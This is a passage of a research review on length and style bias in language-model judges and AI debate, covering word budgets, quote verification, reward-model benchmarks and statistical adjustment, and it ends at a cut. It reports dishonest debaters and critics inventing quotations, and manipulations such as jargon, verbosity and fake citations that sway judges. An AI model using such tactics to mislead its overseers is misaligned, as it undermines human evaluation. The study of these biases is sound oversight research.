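In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted in at least 25 battles, without pooling their votes. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04, which is no better than chance. With Elo ratings from the same votes, it was 0.43.

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that aggregate rankings fail most users. Noise probably explains much of this result, because the average user submitted only 59 queries and the data cover 20 models. A model that won its only battle with a user can go to the top of that user's Bradley–Terry ranking, whereas in Elo it gains 16 points if the two models started with equal ratings. Partial pooling would keep each user's ranking close to the overall one until the user had cast enough votes to justify a difference.

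The study relates users' rankings to the topics and writing style of their own queries. It does not estimate how much each user rewards length or formatting in the answers, so it does not show whether style coefficients should vary by user.

### Question types and topics

Arena chose the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for its search leaderboard in August 2025 because response style had different effects there than in chat. It planned to study those effects, and its changelog records no reversal of that choice through 26 October 2026. The announcement gave no coefficients, so it is unclear which features had different effects or in which direction. One possible explanation is that longer search answers cite more sources, which would make length a better sign of quality than it is in chat.

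Using the chat coefficients would have assumed that search voters respond to style as chat voters do. Leaving style out of the regression is also an assumption, because it sets the style coefficients to zero. Partial pooling would start from the chat coefficients and adjust them as search votes accumulated.

The same judge can also appear biased on one set of questions and fair on another. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge all 419 pairs in LLMBar, which has human labels for the better answer. On the "Natural" subset, the judge chose the longer answer 55% of the time, and the longer answer was better 56% of the time. On "Neighbor", one of the subsets whose wrong answers are designed to be attractive, the judge chose the longer answer 40% of the time, but the longer answer was better only 13% of the time. A correction for length and formatting, fitted with the human labels, raised the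 judge's agreement with those labels from 58% to 86% on Neighbor but barely changed it on Natural, from 94% to 93%.

These results are consistent with a single length coefficient across subsets. A constant bonus for length would change few verdicts on Natural, where the judge evidently decided most comparisons on content, but could change many on Neighbor, where the judge was close to chance before correction.

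Separate coefficients for debate topics carry a risk that separate coefficients for judges do not. Two judges can read identical arguments, but debates about law and medicine contain different ones. Suppose a judge rewards length by 0.5 per unit on both topics and gives the true side log-odds of 0.4 on merit. The true side's length score averages 0.1 in legal debates and −0.1 in medical ones, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each. Without ground-truth labels, the approximation used earlier for debates between copies of one model gives

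- legal debates: 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 / (0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.9
- medical debates: 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.1 / (0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.1

The regression gives a large difference between topics even though the judge treats length identically in both. A single coefficient for both topics would be correct, at about 0.5, but only because the two errors cancel. The analyst would need ground-truth labels or paired renderings from each topic to catch the mistake.

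Arena's search votes and LLMBar's instruction-following pairs show that style can matter more on some tasks than on others. Neither consists of debates, so they don't show how much the coefficients would differ between a legal debate and a scientific one.

### Strong judges on hard arguments

The strong judges that gained nothing from correction were assessing short factual statements, many of which they could probably check from memory, whereas debate is meant for questions the judge cannot settle so easily. Xu and colleagues limit their finding to the models and prompt they tested.

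*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a much harder task, choosing between proposals for AI safety experiments. The labels were the preferences of ten experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers. The other eighteen models scored within the range expected from guessing.

Claude Opus 4.8 was among the eighteen models near chance. On the factual answers, it had found all five correct ones, with an elaboration coefficient of 0.05. Its neutrality toward elaboration there may reflect how easy the answers were to check.

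With 92 pairs, the accuracy figures have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and probably more because the pairs reuse only 50 proposals. The labels are expert preferences, not known answers. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept pairs for which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had given scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

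Reversing the order in which two proposals were presented changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models with larger shifts tended to be less accurate, even when their probabilities were averaged over both orders.

The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions in their rubric not to focus on this. They relied on the question in 42% of their explanations when both proposals addressed the same one, but in only 5% when the proposals came from different questions. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on same-question pairs, though there were only 18 such pairs. Opposing debaters address the same question, so a judge might also reward the argument that fits the question's wording over the one with better evidence.

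Claude Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort. No other model improved with effort both when comparing pairs and when scoring proposals one at a time.

Near-chance accuracy suggests that the models learned little from the content that helped them match the experts. Other features may therefore have had more influence, but the low accuracy does not show that length or formatting drove the verdicts. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are more direct evidence about style. It also found all five correct factual answers, with a moderate elaboration coefficient of 0.46, but when Macharla Vasu and colleagues had it review whole research papers, it favoured confident versions over tentative ones by 7 to 1. Hedging and elaboration are different features, so the two results do not measure the same bias. They still make it unsafe to assume that a judge who ranks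 simple facts correctly will ignore style in a difficult argument. Testing the judge on arguments as hard as those it will read, each written in two styles, would give a better estimate of style's effect.

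## Word budgets and quote limits compared with later adjustment

Debate organisers can also deal with style before the judge reads anything. They can set a word budget for each debater and have software check quotations against the source text. Debate researchers have mostly preferred limits, while leaderboards let chatbots write as much as they like and adjust the votes afterwards.

### Word budgets for debaters and consultants

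In Khan and colleagues' debates about short stories, each of the two debaters could write up to 150 words in each of three rounds, so a full transcript had at most 900 words. In consultancy, the baseline with a single adviser who may be defending the wrong answer, the consultant could write up to 300 words per round, for the same maximum. The team began matching the totals in its sixth experiment with human judges, to rule out the possibility that debate did better only because the judge had more to read.

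The prompt asked debaters for 100 words, and a program rejected any argument outside the range of 70 to 150. For consultants, the target was 200 words and the range was 140 to 300. Because this rejection sampling discards some arguments, the program drew three candidates for every one it needed. The strongest debaters used best-of-16 sampling, in which a model picks the most persuasive of sixteen arguments, so the program drew 48 candidates per turn.

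If fewer than sixteen candidates passed, the program filled the remaining places with rejected ones. It shortened those that were too long and added a note about the cut. When a cut fell inside a quotation, the program closed the quotation so that the quote check could still be run on the remaining words. It left candidates that were too short unchanged, so some could be below the lower limit.

A preference for longer arguments could still affect choices within the permitted range. In the main experiments, GPT-4-Turbo both chose among the sixteen candidates and judged the debates, so it could pick a 140-word argument over an equally good 80-word one. In practice, arguments by GPT-4-Turbo debaters stayed close to the 100-word target.

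The team adopted the budget after finding that ratings rose when debaters had targets of 100, 200 or 300 words. They found this in a tournament on 291 questions between six debaters, which were versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. The tournament measured persuasiveness, not judge accuracy, so it does not show how much a limit improves the judge's verdicts.

Length limits may matter less for human judges. In November 2023, Khan and colleagues gave people arguments of either 80 to 110 words or 300 to 350 words on 32 questions. Across the eight experiments up to and including the main human test, accuracy in debates without judge participation ranged from 86% to 92%. This suggests tripling the length made no large difference, although the experiments also differed in their debaters, prompts and questions. In an earlier survey of sixteen judges, nine said longer debate arguments were easier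 to judge and six said length made no difference.

Model judges benefited little from extra text. Their accuracy was highest after one or two rounds, and weaker judges became less accurate as the debate went on. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) similarly found that, on programming and logic problems, judges did about as well with a proposed answer and a single critique as after further rounds of argument.

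### Verified quotes and quote budgets

Because the judge had not read the story, a debater defending the wrong answer could have made up a scene to support it. To prevent this, Khan and colleagues had debaters tag their quotations so that a program could check them against the story. The program ignored punctuation and capitalization, and labelled exact matches as verified and the rest as unverified. The prompt told judges to trust only verified quotes, but model judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

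The judge was more accurate when debaters could present only quotes than when they could add their own arguments. Accuracy was lowest when they presented arguments without quotes, and the same was true in consultancy. The team still allowed quotes and arguments together, because it considered this more natural for human readers. Thirteen of the sixteen judges in the survey said they relied mostly on the quotes.

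A length coefficient cannot distinguish a genuine quotation from an invented one, because 20 words add the same amount to an argument's word count either way. An analyst could add the number of unverified quotes as another covariate, but software would still have to identify them. An invented quotation might also have changed how the judge understood the rest of the debate, and subtracting a fixed amount per quote would not undo that.

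Michael and colleagues also limited the amount of evidence. Their human debaters had 750 characters per turn, of which at most 250 could be verified quotes. Consultants had 1,500 characters per turn, of which at most 500 could be quotes. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could reveal at most 1.8% of a story per round. Without some limit, the debaters could eventually have revealed the whole story, and the judge would have known as much as they did.

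The judges in that study decided when to stop, and they lost 0.05 points for each extra round. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, so another round improved their score only if it raised that probability by more than about 3.5% of its value, for example from 80% to 83%. Debates contained 68% as much text and 61% as much quoted evidence as consultancies. This pressure to finish may have reduced accuracy. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, which left the debaters no chance to respond.

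A quote budget makes debaters choose the passages that matter most. Without one, a debater can paste in ten passages. A length correction can lower the debater's score afterward, but the judge has still had to read all ten and may have missed the important one.

Verifying a quote shows only that its words appear in the story. Because the program ignores punctuation, it would pass a character's question that a debater presents as a statement. Debaters can also quote accurately but selectively. In Khan and colleagues' main human test, judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, although both used verified quotes. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, judges had failed to extract the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. A debate opponent can supply the missing evidence, but may fail to find or use it. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong,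 the honest debater had used its evidence poorly, usually by choosing weak quotes.

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates in which the judge can rely on verified evidence. Many questions have no single text that contains the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gave debaters reference sources and had them cite these over three rounds. A citation identifies the claimed source, but someone still has to check that the source supports the claim.

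In mathematics, the source text can be part of the debate itself. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution it was attacking, despite a word limit, and the judge was easily swayed. A program could have caught the false quotations by searching the solution for them.

Elasky and colleagues' judges could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, but a critic could still point to something checkable, such as an input that makes a program fail. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the answer much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony.

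### Keeping models to a length

Models often miss the length a prompt asks for. In the word-count tournament, Claude sometimes exceeded its target by 70 words, while GPT-4-Turbo was more precise. This is why Khan and colleagues used a filter as well as the instruction.

Carro and colleagues instructed debaters to stay within 100 words per turn, mainly to hold human judges' attention. Each debater had three turns, so a debate came to about 600 words. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. They did not limit the original solution, so the budget restrained the critic more than the solver.

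*Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes TreeDebater, a system for spoken competitive debates, which have no correct answer. Each side has four minutes for its opening statement, four for its rebuttal and two for its closing statement. At 130 words per minute, that allows 520, 520 and 260 words. Word counts are only a rough guide to speaking time because some words take longer to say than others.

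TreeDebater converts each draft into audio and measures its duration. If the length is wrong, the system prompts the model to revise the speech to a different word count, until one request has produced a speech that is too short and another has produced one that is too long. It then uses binary search, which tries the midpoint between the two word counts and repeats on the half that must contain a suitable value. For example, if a request for 520 words produces a speech that is too long and a request for 400 produces one that is too short, the next request is for 460. If that speech is also too long, the next request is for 430.

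The search depends on the model writing more when the prompt sets a higher word count. Gemini generally did so, but DeepSeek's drafts sometimes did not follow the requested length. The system therefore stops after ten attempts and uses the latest draft.

In the experiments, Wang and colleagues also cut off any speech that ran over time, removing everything from the last sentence that did not fit. The rival system had a word budget in its prompt but no comparable search, and it always ran over, especially in closing statements, so it lost the ends of its speeches. If the strongest point comes last, a hard cut can do more damage than the excess length suggests. Revising the draft at least lets the debater decide what to leave out.

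### What limits and adjustments cost

Limits change the arguments, while an adjustment changes only how the analyst uses the verdict.

| | Word and quote limits | Later adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Information lost | Anything the debater had to leave out | None from the transcript, but some real merit may disappear from the verdict |
| How a debater can adapt | Pack more into each word, or use tone and formatting | Exploit errors in the coefficient or features it omits |
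| Assumptions | A good case fits within the limit | The coefficient measures the judge's taste and not the quality of the argument |
| Questions that need long answers | The judge may see an incomplete case | The judge sees the whole case, but the correction may penalise its length |
| Ease of audit | Anyone can count words and search for quotes | A reader needs the data, the formula and the reasons for its assumptions |

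An analyst who doubts an adjustment can return to the raw verdicts and fit another one. A word or quote limit is harder to reverse, because finding out what a debater would have said under a looser one requires a new debate.

Rejection sampling can also remove useful evidence. If debaters' concessions tend to be short, a 70-word minimum will discard some of them and replace them with longer arguments for the wrong side. This makes the test of debate harder, but it also hides a sign that the debater did not believe its own case.

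The evidence on tight limits is mixed. Kenton and colleagues found that their solver reached similar peak accuracy with critiques of up to 50, 100 and 150 words, but they warn that the limits kept the critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth. In 26% of the short-story debates that human judges got wrong, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotes, and in 14% the story only implied it. A larger budget might have helped in some of these debates, since an inference from several passages takes more space than a single decisive quote.

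Equal budgets can also favour one side. Suppose each debater has 150 words, and the dishonest one makes ten false claims of 15 words each. If refuting a claim takes 50 words, the honest debater can answer only three in its next turn. Raising both budgets might not help, because the dishonest debater could use the extra words to make more false claims. Requiring each debater to defend one central claim would address the problem more directly. Length adjustment would not address it, because both debaters wrote 150 words.

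Designers can set different budgets for different questions, such as 100 words for a date and 500 for a proof, as long as both sides get the same allowance. They then have to judge in advance how many words the correct argument needs, which may be difficult when nobody knows the answer. Adjusting for length later avoids that choice, but the analyst then has to decide how much of the extra length was worth reading.

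Dividing an argument into small pieces can also do harm. Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic and limited the number of characters in each numbered step. Its accuracy peaked lower and later fell faster than it did without that format. They suggest that meeting the format left the solver less capacity for the mathematics.

Debaters can adapt to both word limits and later length adjustments. Under a word limit, they can no longer gain by writing more, but they can still change their tone and layout. Kenton and colleagues' critic, limited to 150 words, turned to bold type and emphatic language. Debaters can do the same under a length adjustment, and if it subtracts more credit for length than the judge added, they also gain by writing less.

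### Adjusting verdicts within a budget

The two methods can work together, because a budget reduces the differences in length that an adjustment has to deal with. The normalised difference between arguments of 150 and 70 words is

(150 − 70) / (150 + 70) = 0.36

This is the largest value possible when both arguments fall within Khan and colleagues' range. It stays the same over three rounds if one debater writes 150 words in each round and the other writes 70, since the totals are 450 and 210.

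The table shows how much this could matter for a judge with a length coefficient of 2, the value used earlier to correct single verdicts. The last column gives the longer argument's chance of beating an equally good shorter one.

| Permitted length | Largest normalised difference | Advantage in log-odds | Chance for the longer argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–150 words | 0.36 | 0.73 | 67% |
| 80–110 words | 0.16 | 0.32 | 58% |
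| 300–350 words | 0.08 | 0.15 | 54% |
| Up to 150 words, no minimum | Almost 1 | Almost 2 | 88% |

The ratio between the longest and shortest permitted arguments sets the largest possible relative difference in length. A range of 300 to 350 words is therefore stricter than one of 80 to 110, although it spans more words. A maximum alone does not limit this ratio, because one debater could write almost nothing, but in practice debaters have a strong reason to use most of their allowance. Narrow ranges have a similar effect to AdapAlpaca's length matching, but they apply before the judge reads the arguments.

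Smaller length differences also make the length coefficient harder to estimate. In close debates, its standard error is roughly 2/(s√n), where s is the standard deviation of the normalised length difference and n is the number of yes-or-no verdicts. With 400 verdicts, the standard error is 0.33 when s is 0.3 and 1.0 when s is 0.1. But the correction for a debate with a length difference of s is equally uncertain in both cases, because the analyst multiplies the coefficient by s. The correction's standard error is 2/√n, or 0.1 in log-odds.

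A budget does not necessarily prevent over-correction. As shown earlier, a correction without ground-truth labels removes a share of the true side's merit that depends only on μ/s, where μ is that side's average length advantage. If μ and s are both 0.3 without a budget and both 0.1 with one, the correction removes half of that merit in either case, even though the budget makes the arguments much closer in length.

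The budget helps if it reduces μ more than s. When both debaters aim for 100 words, the remaining differences in length may come mostly from how precisely the model hits its target rather than from one side having more to say. If μ falls to 0.02 while s is 0.1, the correction removes only about 4% of the merit. An analyst can check this by comparing the lengths of true and false arguments written under the budget, using questions with known answers. If true arguments are still consistently longer or shorter, paired renderings within the same word limits would give a safer estimate of the coefficient.

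## Testing an adjustment against known answers and controlled rewrites

An analyst who has adjusted a set of verdicts, with or without a word budget, can test the result in three ways:

- The accuracy test uses questions with known answers and asks whether the adjusted verdicts pick the true answer more often than the raw ones.
- The style test rewrites an argument without changing its content and asks whether the adjusted verdict stays where it was.
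- The substance test changes the content but keeps the style, for example by replacing a sound step with a faulty one, and asks whether the adjusted verdict still moves.

A rule can easily pass the style test without judging the arguments well. For example, one that assigns each side a 50% chance in every debate passes perfectly, although it ignores the arguments.

A more realistic adjustment can also pass the style test and fail the accuracy test. Suppose a judge can't follow the content and always picks the longer argument, and the correct side writes the longer argument in 60% of debates. The judge's raw verdicts are then right 60% of the time. An adjustment that removes exactly this preference for length leaves the verdicts random, so accuracy falls to 50%. Accuracy falls because length, though a bad reason to pick a side, was correlated with the truth in those debates.

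### Less style bias without more truth

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that separates style from correctness for reward models. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which made it false. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false version raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66, whereas the error had lowered the score by only 0.01.

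RM-Bench has a right and a wrong answer to each prompt, each written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. In the three "Easy" ones the right answer has the more elaborate style, in the three "Normal" ones the styles match, and in the three "Hard" ones the wrong answer is more elaborate.

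In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used these groups to reduce the style bias of a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B. They estimated how each training pair affected the model's performance on each group, reweighted the pairs, and retrained the model. They set a target of worse results on Easy and better results on Hard. A second version set separate targets for each subject area. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

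| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Reweighted, three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |
| Reweighted, fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 |

The version with three targets gained 14.2 points on Hard, which would look like a large improvement on its own, but it lost 14.0 on Easy. Half the difference between Easy and Hard in log-odds roughly measures how much style matters to the model, and it fell from 1.13 to 0.38. The log-odds of choosing correctly between answers of matching style, which depend on substance, fell slightly from 0.88 to 0.80. The model relied much less on style but was no better at recognising correct answers.

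The version with fifteen targets did raise average accuracy, by 1.7 points, but it lost 4.3 points on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2.

Some of RM-Bench's rewrites change content as well as style. GPT-4o wrote the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones, and in the chat category this cut the right answers from an average of 351 tokens to 40, which is too short to keep all the content. The comparisons between Markdown and plain text come closer to the same-content test, because GPT-4o was instructed to remove the formatting without changing the content.

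### LLMBar, SummEval and Nectar

Xu and colleagues ran the accuracy test on LLMBar. Correcting GPT-4o-mini's verdicts for length and formatting raised agreement with the human labels from 0.58 to 0.86 on the Neighbor subset and from 0.63 to 0.80 on Manual, both of which contain attractive wrong answers. Agreement on the Natural subset was almost unchanged.

The correction is a logistic regression that predicts the human label from three inputs: the judge's preference averaged over both orders, the difference in word count, and the difference in Markdown markers. Xu and colleagues fitted it on four-fifths of the data, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every pair had been in the test portion. Each pair's label was therefore predicted by a regression fitted without that pair, but the training and test labels came from the same benchmark.

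Neighbor also has an easy shortcut. The better answer is longer in only 13% of its pairs, so always picking the shorter answer would be right about 87% of the time without consulting the judge. The corrected verdicts did no better than this rule. A fair accuracy test should therefore also compare them with a regression that uses the style features but not the judge's preference. If that regression does as well as the corrected verdicts, the gain came from the labels.

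A correction fitted this way can pass the accuracy test but fail the style test. When short answers are usually right, the regression may overcorrect for the judge's bias toward length and give short answers a bonus. Harmless padding would then lower an answer's adjusted score even if the padding had not affected the judge's original score.

Where longer texts tended to have better reference scores, correction lowered recall, from 0.52 to 0.43 over 20 SummEval articles and from 0.58 to 0.52 on Nectar. For these two datasets, Xu and colleagues used a different correction from the one that helped on LLMBar. They assumed that quality was unrelated to length and gave the model no labels. A regression fitted to SummEval's human scores could have avoided correcting for length. The Nectar evidence is weaker than the SummEval evidence because Nectar's reference rankings come from GPT-4, which rewards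 detail. Part of the drop in recall on Nectar may come from removing a bias that those rankings share.

### Adding reference scores to the regression

*Play Favorites* used reference scores to ask whether judges' apparent taste for length was a bias in the first place. Nine language models answered 596 prompts and then graded all 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as completeness and logical correctness. Three trained people also graded every answer, and the average of their scores served as the reference. The regression had the form

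judge's score = constants + β × human score + λ × length + terms for favouring related models

where β and λ could differ from judge to judge. The length measure compared each answer with the other answers to the same prompt and passed the result through tanh, as AlpacaEval does.

The link between length and the judges' scores effectively disappeared once the regression included the human scores. This is more striking because the human scores were noisy, with the raters' agreement beyond chance averaging only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When a regression controls for quality using a noisy measure, some of quality's effect normally shows up as an effect of length.

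Human scores can also hide a preference for length that people and models share. *Play Favorites* acknowledges that its method assumes such shared preferences. That might be acceptable for chatbot answers, but a debate has a true answer, and replacing the human score with a ground-truth label would reveal the preference even if everyone shared it.

### The anchor gate

Labels are scarce where debate would be most useful, so Xu and colleagues propose using a few of them to decide whether to correct at all. In their "trusted-anchor gate", the analyst obtains K labelled pairs, the anchors, from people or a strong model, and applies the correction only if the corrected model agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one.

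Xu and colleagues tested the gate on 60 pools of texts with five judges, drawing a new set of anchors 100 times per pool, which gave 6,000 decisions for each value of K. A false enable is a decision to correct for length or elaboration when it was a legitimate sign of quality.

| Anchors | Correction applied where it helps | False enables | Pools with a false enable | Upper bound on that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
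| 5 | 22% | 2 | 2 of 60 | 11.5% |
| 10 | 34% | 0 | 0 of 60 | 6.0% |
| 20 | 49% | 0 | 0 of 60 | 6.0% |
| 40 | 59% | 0 | 0 of 60 | 6.0% |
| 60 | 51% | 0 | 0 of 60 | 6.0% |

The 6,000 decisions included no false enables, but they came from only 60 pools, and the hundred decisions within each pool share the same texts and verdicts. The independent observations are therefore the pools. If 6% of all pools were prone to a false enable, the chance of seeing none in 60 would be 0.94⁶⁰, or about 2.4%. A true rate of 6% is thus about the highest that the data leave plausible, and lowering that bound would require more pools.

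The gate errs on the side of leaving the correction off. Even with 40 anchors, it applied a useful correction only 59% of the time, and recall in those pools averaged 0.76, compared with 0.85 if the correction had always been on. One reason is that anchors are informative only where the raw and corrected verdicts disagree. If a correction reverses 15% of verdicts, only about six of 40 anchors are informative.

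Forty labels from a strong model cost about $0.14 at July 2026 prices, ten times as much as the cheap judge's comparisons for one pool. If the decision carries over to similar pools, the labels are a one-off expense, and over 100 pools they add about 10% to the cost of the judge's comparisons.

In debates, the anchors would have to come from questions with known answers, and the analyst would have to assume that the decision also holds for questions nobody can answer. If the labels come from a strong model that shares the judge's bias toward elaborate arguments, the raw verdicts will match those labels better than the adjusted verdicts do, and the gate will leave the bias in place.

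### The study of manipulated detective debates

Most of the evidence so far concerns single answers. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues showed human judges detective debates drawn from four short stories. Each side gave a factual account of the case, then an accusation, then a rebuttal.

Each of the four stories had one plain debate and sixteen manipulated ones, for a total of 68 debates. The manipulated debates applied each of the four techniques to each side, in two versions. The factual accounts at the start were identical in all debates about a story.

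Liu and colleagues analyzed 369 of the 400 people who completed the study, excluding those who failed a recall check or read implausibly fast. Each person judged one debate and earned a $0.50 bonus for choosing the debater who accused the real culprit. The pooled shift toward the manipulated side was 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

| Technique | What the manipulated side did | Participants | Shift (points) | 95% interval |
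|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one opening reason | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Relied on one kind of faulty reasoning | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Put ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Wrote more and added a supporting reason | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

The study was too small to establish an effect for any single technique or to show whether the four differ. Jargon comes closest to passing the same-content test. A fallacy changes the inference, so a good judge might justifiably respond to it, as it might to the extra reason in the verbose speeches.

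The 8.6 points are half the difference between how often people chose the first speaker when that speaker used the manipulation (66.9%) and when the second speaker did (49.7%). But in the plain debates, people chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. Compared with that rate, manipulation gained the first speaker nothing and gained the second speaker 21 points. The regression assumes an equal shift in both directions and predicts 61.0% for the plain debates. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so the mismatch may be chance.

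Speaking order appeared to matter even more than manipulation. Participants were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In plain debates the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. However, the true side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the effect of order cannot be separated from the difficulty of the stories. Among people who explained their choices, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the true side spoke first and 51% and 29% in the others, perhaps because the first two were easier. This problem does not affect the estimate for manipulation, because Liu and colleagues applied manipulation to both sides within every story.

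Two other features limit how far the estimate generalises. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had moved at least one of six model judges. Some of the effects on these models were large. In one story, five of the six chose the real culprit's accuser in the plain debate, and none did after the opponent adopted jargon. The interval also comes from resampling participants, so it doesn't account for how the effect might vary across stories.

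### What an adjustment would have to recover

In an even contest, a shift of 8.6 percentage points raises a side's chance from 50% to 58.6%, an increase of 0.35 in log-odds. The fitted coefficient was 0.37, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.60. The coefficient is slightly larger than 0.35 because the contests were not even, and a given change in log-odds moves a probability less when the probability is further from 50%.

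An adjustment would have to subtract about 0.37 from the manipulated side's log-odds, which would reverse any verdict that gave that side between 50% and 59%. A single participant's vote has no log-odds, so the adjustment needs either the combined votes of several people or a judge who states a probability.

The adjustment also has to identify which side used the manipulation. Word count could help with verbosity and a list of technical terms with jargon, but counting fallacies requires following the argument. People were bad at spotting manipulation. Only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate named the manipulated side, while 49% of those who read a debate without manipulation thought they had noticed bias.

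Detection errors weaken the adjustment. Suppose software identifies the manipulated side correctly in 80% of debates and picks the wrong side in the rest. A regression on the software's output would estimate a coefficient of about 0.22. Subtracting 0.22 from the identified side reduces the bias in 80% of debates but increases it in the other 20%, so the average bias falls by only 0.13, from 0.37 to 0.24.

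Even an adjustment that cancelled the manipulation exactly would have done little for accuracy here. It would pass the style test, but accuracy would only return to its level in the plain debates, where participants were right about 51% of the time, roughly chance. Relying on the most confident participants would not have helped either, since they were right less than half the time.

Adjustment has more accuracy to preserve when judges learn something from the debate. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people were right 57.6% of the time after a debate, or 0.31 in log-odds. If a manipulation raised a side's log-odds of winning by 0.37, the true side would win 66% of the time when it used the manipulation and 49% when its opponent did. Correct adjustment would restore 58% in both cases. If both sides used the manipulation equally often, adjustment would hardly change average accuracy, but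 the false side could no longer gain from manipulating.

### A crossed design for debates

Many tests of judges cover only cases where the wrong answer is better presented. Yin and colleagues, for example, added invented citations to wrong answers and left the right ones plain. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, and 90.6% when the prompt warned it about appeals to authority. The higher score doesn't establish that the warning improved the model's judgment, because a judge that always rejected the answer with citations would score 100% on the same test, yet would be wrong whenever a true answer cited its sources.

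A crossed design gives each side a plain and an embellished version of its argument and tests all four combinations. Suppose the true side's content is worth 0.6 in log-odds and the judge adds 0.5 for embellishment. The table gives the true side's chance of winning under the raw verdict, a correct adjustment that subtracts 0.5, and an excessive one that subtracts 1.2.

| True side | False side | Raw | Correct adjustment | Excessive adjustment |
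|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Embellished | Plain | 75% | 65% | 48% |
| Plain | Embellished | 52% | 65% | 79% |
| Embellished | Embellished | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Average | | 64% | 65% | 64% |

A test like Yin and colleagues' would include only the third row, where the excessive adjustment looks best. The averages barely differ, and the over-correction shows only in the second row, so accuracy needs to be reported for each cell.

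The two middle rows also yield the style coefficient. If L₁ is the true side's log-odds when only it is embellished, and L₂ its log-odds when only its opponent is, then

style coefficient = (L₁ − L₂) / 2

advantage of truth = (L₁ + L₂) / 2

For the raw values 1.1 and 0.1, these give 0.5 and 0.6. Comparing the first and last rows shows whether embellishment changes how well the judge recognises the truth. If clear layout helps the judge follow a proof, the true side will do better when both sides are clearly laid out.

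Each reply also has to fit whichever version it answers. Liu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having each debater respond to a planned claim rather than the opponent's actual wording. With the same method, either version of one side's speeches could be paired with either version of the other side's. The two versions would still have to pass the same-content test.

Each question should run every combination in both speaking orders, for a total of eight debates, so that speaking order isn't confounded with question difficulty. A model judge can read all eight, each in a fresh session, but a person should read only one because it would give away the content of the rest.

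The three tests require two more sets of debates. For the substance test, the experimenter replaces the true side's decisive evidence with irrelevant material of the same length and style, and the adjusted verdict should move against that side. For the accuracy test, the experimenter adds ordinary, unedited debates. Style is independent of truth in the crossed cells by design, but the two may be correlated in ordinary debates, so an adjustment that works in all four cells could still lower accuracy there.

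The analyst should fit the coefficient on some topics and test it on others. If legal questions supply both the fitting and the test data, the coefficient can reflect a tendency for short legal arguments to be right, much as a rule favouring short answers does well on LLMBar's Neighbor pairs. Holding out whole topics exposes this problem, but holding out single questions within a topic may not.

The detective study shows roughly how many judgments are needed. With n judgments in each of the two middle cells, the standard error of the style coefficient is roughly √(2/n). Liu and colleagues had about 148 judgments per cell for the pooled estimate, so its standard error was about 0.12, but only about 37 per cell for each technique, which raised the standard error to about 0.23. To have an 80% chance of detecting a coefficient of 0.37 for one technique, they would have needed about 117 judgments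 per cell, or roughly 235 people per technique instead of the 74 or so they had.

The power of an accuracy test depends on how many verdicts the adjustment reverses. Suppose it reverses 60 verdicts out of 400, correcting 40 and making 20 wrong. Accuracy rises by 5 points, and the net gain of 20 verdicts has a standard error of about √60, or 7.7, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. If the adjustment reverses only 12 verdicts, correcting eight and making four wrong, the net gain of four has a standard error of 3.5, and 12 reversals are too few to show whether the adjustment helped. Several verdicts on the same question are not independent, so the analyst should count questions, as Xu and colleagues counted pools.

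## Adjusted verdicts as a reward for training debaters

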